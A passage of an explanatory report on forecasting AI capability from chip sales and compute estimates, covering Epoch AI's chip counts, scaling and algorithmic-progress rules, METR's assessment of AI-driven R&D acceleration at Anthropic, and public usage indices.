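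Blackwell provides a better test, because the model's estimate still differs from Nvidia's figure. Huang reported 6 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. It may have assumed Blackwell prices that were too high, or assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

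The model estimates 6.8 million chips across both generations, within 3% of Huang's 7 million, because it overestimates one generation and underestimates the other. These errors offset each other less in computing power, since each missing Blackwell chip counts for 2.5 H100s. If all the Blackwell chips are of the faster kinds, the model's total is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents, which is still good for an outside estimate.

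### Weaker evidence for other designers

| Designer | Starting point | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own Compute revenue | Prices and the mix of generations |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue | How much of it comes from AI chips |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom | Google's share, Broadcom's margin and the mix of chips |
| Amazon | One public statement | Timing, and the number of older and newer chips |
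| Huawei | Analysts' reports | Which analyst is right |
| Cambricon | Unit sales in its annual report | How fast the chip is |

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and buys them from Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Broadcom says about 65% of such revenue, or about $13 billion, came from custom processors, and analysts attribute about 90% of that to Google. Google therefore spent roughly $12 billion.

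No one outside Google and Broadcom knows the price Google pays Broadcom for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and assuming that Broadcom keeps 50–65% of the selling price as gross profit. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%. The same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

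Epoch AI's estimate of the mix of TPU versions is based largely on conversations with experts. After new advice in January 2026, Epoch AI assumed that Google had switched to faster versions earlier than previously thought. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%.

The largest known error concerns Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's total from two data centres built for Anthropic, which together held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025. It had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Its first published estimate was 2.5 million. In a note to the data released in January 2026, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" that the total was more than 2 million. A week later, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million.

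The correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total at the time. A large error in the estimate for one of the smaller designers therefore has little effect on the global total, though it would badly mislead anyone using the estimate to study Amazon or Anthropic.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail. Epoch AI also suggests that the government figure may count only chips made entirely within China. The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That range looks too narrow because it excludes any total near the Commerce Department's.

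Cambricon's unit sales are better documented than Nvidia's, but reports of its chip's speed conflict. Its annual report gives 117,436 units sold in 2025, of which about 110,000 were data-centre AI chips. At the central estimate of 0.26 H100s per chip, Cambricon's sales for the year come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

### The total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, estimated the world's stock of AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents. That count ended partway through the last quarter of 2025 because Nvidia and Broadcom had not yet reported the rest. Using later results, Epoch AI estimated a stock of about 20 million by the end of 2025, with over half coming from that year's sales.

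In January, Epoch AI measured growth by fitting an exponential curve to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. Sales grew 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means they doubled every seven months (six to eight). The interval reflects only how far the quarters scatter around the curve, not the uncertainty about prices and chip mix in each quarter's estimate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

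Epoch AI's newest estimate, from October 2026, is that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The new rate is below the whole January interval, but much of the difference arises because the January curve included the surge of 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant, and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, starts to appear in its revenue.

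As with METR's time horizons, the forecaster has to choose which past period's growth rate to extrapolate. At 3.3-fold growth a year, quarterly sales would be about 11 times as high after two years, compared with about six times at 2.5-fold.

The estimated stock also depends on how computing power is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 analysis in which the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured in H100-equivalents, the usual unit. At that pace, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million a year later. But capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on a new index that also includes memory and communication between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. Epoch AI notes in another analysis that H100-equivalents work best for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. Using them to estimate how many agents the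 world's chips can run would underestimate the growth.

### From chips sold to chips in use

Nvidia's sales figures overstate the computing power that developers have at the time, because a chip that has been sold may not be in use yet. The buyer has to install it in a data centre and supply it with power, and may then rent it to somebody else.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and operation, with one quarter the most typical. In a fast-growing stock, this matters a great deal. If the number of chips ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the share not yet running is

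1 − 2.5^(−L/4)

where L is the delay in quarters. A delay of one quarter leaves 20% of all the chips idle. The share is 11% for half a quarter and 37% for two.

Component supply sets an upper limit on chip production that doesn't depend on Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI's dataset on chip components estimates how many silicon wafers, how much advanced packaging and how much high-bandwidth memory the leading designers use. Makers finish the silicon about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. If the chip estimates implied more packaging than the world's factories can do, they would have to be wrong. The limit is approximate, and for wafers made with the most advanced process, the supply estimates for 2025 are 4–13% above those of SemiAnalysis.

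Estimates based on component data also have to account for unsold stock. Nvidia's inventory stood at $21.4 billion in January 2026. Reuters reported that this stock included roughly 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, which Nvidia probably meant to sell in China once it had permission.

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then divides that half among companies using analysts' estimates. In 2024, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of the revenue and Meta for 11%. Epoch AI checks these shares against capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom, which seems unlikely. The dataset therefore uses 13%, which removes the fall.

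Knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to tell who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of chip use by five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
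| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or about 30% of the 20 million sold by then. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. A forecaster who used the growth of the world's stock to model the leading developers would therefore have made too low a forecast for that year.

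Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its electricity use. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for the installation delay. Dividing the 1.9 gigawatts by the power that each type of chip needs, including its server and other equipment, gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

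The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. The model uses a wider range for this number because it comes from a competitor that wanted to impress those investors.

Data centres are the only part of the chain that outsiders can see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track when sites get built and how much power they can supply. Epoch AI lists the owner and the user of each of the largest sites separately. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, and Anthropic uses it. Site records can show that capacity exists and is ready, which revenue can't. They set a minimum, and the Trainium2 estimate went wrong when the estimators scaled that minimum up to a total.

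Even a complete list of users and sites would not show how heavily the chips are used. A developer may keep spare capacity for busy hours, and only its internal logs record how many of its chips are idle at a given moment.

### Export controls, smuggling and old chips

US export controls make China's AI chips harder to count because they led Nvidia to design slower chips for the Chinese market and created a trade in smuggled chips.

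The H20, one of the slower chips Nvidia made for China, sold for about $12,000 but counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A billion dollars therefore buys about 12,500 H100-equivalents in H20s, compared with 40,000 in H100s at $25,000 each. An analyst who attributes too little of Nvidia's revenue to China would overestimate the world's computing power.

Smuggling changes where the chips are but not the world total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to the first buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

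The estimate of smuggled chips combines two approaches. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one handles. The medians are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000, but the intervals are so wide that this agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. The main unknown in the first approach is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

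Trade statistics provide independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that the real volume of diverted chips is almost certainly higher than what it found. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used data on AI computing clusters to compare countries. They treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound and omit China from their chart of planned capacity.

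The sales data don't subtract chips that have worn out or that owners have replaced, but this is a small problem. In the January 2026 data, Nvidia and Google's 2022 and 2023 sales add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the stock at the end of 2025 would have been only 8% smaller. The problem would get worse if sales stopped growing, because old chips would then make up a larger part of the total.

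### Orders as forecasts

Revenue-based estimates are less likely than forecasts based on announced orders to count chips that are never delivered, because a company generally can't record revenue for chips until it delivers them. Epoch AI cites reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems by January 2025, and that buyers cancelled or delayed some of the orders after the equipment overheated.

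Sellers' predictions can also be wrong. Intel expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, worth about $3 billion. By mid-2025 it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that Intel reached the target.

Even a delivered and paid-for chip may be weaker evidence of demand if the seller helped finance the purchase. Broadcom has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first instalment was $35 billion for a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the whole quarter at $16.7 billion. Nvidia rents back some of the computing power it has sold and offers it through its own cloud service.

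A count of the world's computing power should still include chips bought with such loans. But the loans weaken the argument that buyers bet with their own money. The supplier and the lenders would bear part of any loss, so the order reflects their optimism as well as the buyer's.

An AI company that commits to buying computing power must predict, often years ahead, how good its models will be and how much customers will pay for them. The people making these predictions can see unreleased models, and their companies stake large sums on being right. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic has agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

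AI chip purchases also reflect the forecasts of very few people, perhaps a few executives' expectations about a few products. Five companies provide slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and they buy partly to serve the same handful of AI developers. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing capacity from Nvidia's customers.

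Those executives read the same test results as the members of expert panels, and panellists in turn read about the executives' spending. So purchases and panels don't provide two independent opinions. Suppose a purchase-based forecast and a panel's forecast are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the two then has an error variance of

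σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging the two forecasts halves the variance if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. With a correlation that high, agreement between the forecasts is hardly more reassuring than either one alone.

A bubble is the extreme case. If everybody expects demand to triple, companies order enough chips to meet it, suppliers report record sales, and panellists raise their forecasts in response to those sales. The orders, sales and forecasts would all be consistent until the expected customers failed to appear. The count of delivered chips would still be right, and the surplus might even make computing power cheaper for researchers, but the extrapolated growth rate would be wrong because buyers with idle chips stop ordering.

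Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the growth in demand is "not speculation". He may be right, as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion within months. But according to Epoch AI, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies can sustain this growth in spending only by drawing on savings or by persuading lenders and investors to share their expectations.

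## From compute to capability

A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips a developer had bought would still need a rule for predicting capability from compute. Analysts derive such rules from past models, but they disagree widely about how much of the progress across those models came from compute.

### Fitting capability to training compute

The simplest rule comes from the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues assume that among models trained in the same way, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

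capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the gain from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the training recipe, meaning the algorithms and the data. Because of the logarithm, the step from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds no more to the score than the step from 10^24 to 10^25, though it takes ten times as much compute.

Separating k from b is hard because developers have used more compute and better methods at the same time. A line fitted to all models would overestimate k by including gains that came from methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate k within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. At that average, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 to the score, a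 little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Once k is known, subtraction gives b for any model with a known score and training compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. This rise measures algorithmic progress. A developer that never increased its training compute would still have gained about 0.3 a year from better methods. The best models gained 0.55 a year in total, so slightly under half of the gain came from larger training runs.

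Dividing the same gain by k converts it into compute saved. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a developer needed about a sixth as much training compute to reach a given score as a year earlier.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because a small change in k changes it a lot. The estimate is fourfold progress a year with the slope from LLaMA 2 and 20-fold with the slope from LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no progress to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much, and they trust its slope less.

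Other methods also leave the rate of efficiency progress uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole training process. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers, and it did in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

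### Methods that pay off only at scale

The regression also assumes that better methods raise b but do not change k. If so, a new method saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to try to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had less than doubled its efficiency. All of them together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the type of network that was common before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have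 predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements' effects partly overlap.

Much of the missing progress appeared when Gundlach and colleagues increased the compute. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves faster with scale than the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level. The gap grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. The improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute only a factor of 2.6.

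Together these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold, of which 88% (measured in logarithms) depends on scale. For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold. Much of the apparently steady progress from new inventions may therefore come from a few inventions that became more valuable as developers bought more chips.

The measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of its network at a time, needs about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year without inventing anything new. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so measured progress is zero, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year.

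The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues found that the scale-dependent methods would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller. Their study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which became important later.

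### Why the time horizon might follow compute

Developers also need compute to find better methods, because they have to test ideas with experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this relationship to forecast capability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and conclude that if the growth rate of a developer's research compute halves, the growth rate of its models' time horizon halves too.

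The derivation starts with effective compute, which is training compute, F, multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, A. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon, h, depends only on this product. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of h = γ × (growth of F + growth of A)

where "growth" means the proportional rate per year. The next equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how fast research improves A:

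change in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A positive λ means that more experiments bring faster progress, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

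growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experiments expand faster than this, A speeds up until the balance returns. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes only months, so they ignore the adjustment.

Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, R. All three quantities then grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into

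growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

Both h and R grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. With λ and β fixed, that is possible only if γ was constant too. The horizon therefore grew at a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate. In OpenAI's records, which cover the longest period, the multiple is close to one.

A model with a four-hour horizon must double it 5.4 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, because log2(167/4) = 5.4. At one doubling every seven months, that takes 38 months. Under the rule, if the growth rate of research compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 75 months. A slowdown like the one in Epoch AI's chip estimates, from doubling every seven months to every nine, would increase the total to about 48 months.

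### What the rule assumes

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| The horizon depends only on effective compute | Methods that pay off more in larger training runs |
| Compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress | AI tools that multiply researchers' output |
| Training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute | A shift of chips from one to the other |
| A 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage | Diminishing returns at larger scales |
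| New compute raises capability without delay | Long training runs or late releases |

The labour assumption matters most. The equation for algorithmic progress includes experiments but not researchers' labour. Whitfill and colleagues defend this as plausible and admit that they also chose it to keep the mathematics simple. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

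An appendix adds human researchers to the model. The growth of A then becomes

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of labour]

where α is the weight of labour in research. Estimates for OpenAI put α at about 0.67 and λ/β at about 0.95, and its staff grew 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That correction would no longer be small if AI tools added substantially to human labour. Suppose research compute grows 3.3-fold a year and AI tools also double each researcher's output every year. By the same equation, the horizon would grow about 24% faster than without the tools. A chip maker's accounts would not show the difference, because the number of chips would be the same.

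The assumption of fixed shares is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If a developer puts most of its new chips into experiments, the compute for its training runs lags behind its total research compute, and a forecast based on the total will be too high.

Gundlach and colleagues' results conflict with the assumption about effective compute, because they imply that A depends on the size of the training run. But both their results and the rule support a forecast of a slowdown. A developer that can't afford larger training runs would lose both the direct benefit of the compute and the extra efficiency that its methods have at scale.

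### A test on two model families

If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share a recipe, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

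A regression on 30 data points used one slope throughout and let the height of the line differ for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906), but the points levelled off at the top.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest model and wasted some of its compute. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training result, the R² rose to 0.949.

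The adjusted slope, γ, is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Combining Ho and colleagues' average k with their formula for converting capability into a horizon gives a factor of 4.2 instead. The second estimate is 50% higher, even though both rely partly on Llama 3.1.

Even after the adjustment, a curve with diminishing returns fits the data slightly better than a straight line does. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it rests on only two families. The result supports a constant γ, but it does not test the most important assumption, about whether labour limits research, because the algorithms within a family never change.

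### The forecast to 2033

To forecast the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly.

Under the rule, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its doublings happen after compute growth has slowed. With diminishing returns to compute, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late rather than two.

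So far progress has been faster than the forecast that assumed no slowdown. If the level had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's just over two hours in August 2025, the best models would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, but they had reached about that level by November 2026. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to longer tasks by then, but a lead of more than a year is too large to dismiss.

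The lead does not prove that compute has become less important. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, considers the possibility that much of the recent growth came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The boost would last only while developers could keep increasing this training quickly, which the post predicted they could do for little more than another year. If so, a forecaster who simply replaced the seven-month doubling time with a shorter one would be extrapolating a temporary rate.

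### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where it had access to data on compute and methods that outsiders can only estimate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered the test scores of unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a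 small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

The main result is that Anthropic's models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as in the previous two. Anthropic's earlier published figure, which excluded the newest internal models, was 1.7.

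Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

That caution is justified, because the estimate depends on the choice of comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable changes to the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would explain the gap.

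According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

The pace may have nearly doubled before. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the scores of the best models from all developers and found that growth rose 1.95-fold in spring 2024, a few months before reasoning models appeared. Their method is prone to false alarms, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But if the 2024 break was real, it came well before AI agents did much research, so a similar jump in 2026 is not enough to show that AI caused it.

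### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though it calls this estimate highly uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the estimate is right, then without AI assistance Anthropic's scores would have grown at about 1.2 times the old rate.

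The public evidence for that share is weak. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight. Respondents gave their answers little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

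Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the volume of code instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output if each line is as useful as before. That assumption is doubtful because AI may write longer code for the same job, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

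METR saw better evidence than this, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would have given other developers a roadmap, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but without that information outsiders should treat the 80% as the judgement of well-informed people rather than a measurement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team was not unanimous.

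Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high. Training compute is only part of research compute, and ruling out the first does not rule out the second. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

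Under this formula, progress doubles if effective labour and research compute both double. Labour accounts for 55% of the increase (in logarithms) and compute for 45%. An analyst who overlooked the extra compute would credit the whole increase to labour. Correcting this error in METR's estimate would reduce AI's share from 80% to 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do, so a record of how the company's research compute actually grew would strengthen it. One could also reply that AI deserves credit for the extra compute if Anthropic bought it because AI had made it more useful. But the difference between buying more chips and making researchers more productive on the same chips still matters to a forecaster who works from purchases, because only the extra chips show up in suppliers' revenue and power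 use.

### What chip purchases can still predict

The evidence from 2026 is hardest to reconcile with the assumption that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. It doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, because their rule uses total research compute and METR excluded only training compute. But the rule could explain Anthropic's acceleration only if the exponential growth rate of its research compute had also risen 1.9 times. If that compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, its growth would have had to rise to almost tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research compute grew fourfold in 2025. Faster growth in compute for experiments may well explain part of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

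Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate, because AI systems that do research run on chips. In Tadepalli's simulation model, the supply of automated research depends on how much compute a developer has for running AI and how efficiently the AI uses it. A chip can therefore train a model, run an experiment, or run the agent that designs the experiment. Whitfill and colleagues' equation covers only the first two uses. As agents improve, each chip yields more research, so the ratio between compute growth and horizon growth, which the rule treats as fixed, should rise.

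Hardware purchases still matter, partly because AI doesn't yet seem to help research enough to sustain the acceleration without them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure is rising. Below 15%, progress slows unless a developer keeps adding compute or staff.

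The direct effect of larger training runs is also fairly predictable. With Ho and colleagues' average k, increasing training compute 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, adds about 0.15 a year to the capability score. The contribution of better methods is much harder to estimate, and even a perfect count of chips would leave a threefold range. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023, which would add 0.12 a year, while the tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list would add 0.39.

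Purchases may be a better guide to which developers will lead. If methods yield larger gains at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a company with ten times as many chips as a competitor gets more out of the same published idea, so counting chips alone would understate its advantage.

Hardware orders and data centre schedules can also give early warning of a slowdown. If buyers cut their orders or data centres fell behind schedule, a forecaster could expect slower progress and use Whitfill and colleagues' rule to estimate the delay. The rule would probably overestimate the delay if AI could do some of the work that had previously required more compute or people. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or ideas would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in that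 finding.

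## Public usage, adoption and revenue data

AI developers log how much customers pay and what they ask the models to do, and several companies now publish summaries of these logs. A forecaster might hope to infer a model's capability from them. For example, if lawyers start giving contracts to an AI system, it has presumably become good enough to handle them.

### How a usage index works

The most detailed public record is the Anthropic Economic Index, which describes how people use the company's Claude models. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from both Claude.ai, its consumer product, and its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

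Claude then reads each transcript and matches it to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, count 18,796 such tasks across 1,016 occupations. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude judge how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user allowed, and whether Claude had succeeded.

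To protect privacy, Anthropic publishes only totals, and only for tasks with at least 15 conversations or five different accounts. In January, 17% of O*NET tasks met that threshold. A task missing from the data may have had no usage or too little to publish.

The last step is to adjust for population. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define

usage index = a country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

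India has 7.2% of the use and about 27% of the working-age population in the countries counted, a ratio of 0.27. Israel has the highest ratio, 7, and Nigeria's is 0.2.

The index is a ratio of two shares, so it can't measure overall growth. If every country doubled its use, no value would change. Task shares have the same limitation, since coding can fall as a share of conversations even as the amount of code people write with Claude grows.

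Machine classification adds errors that a bigger sample doesn't reduce. The share that a classifier reports for a task is

reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

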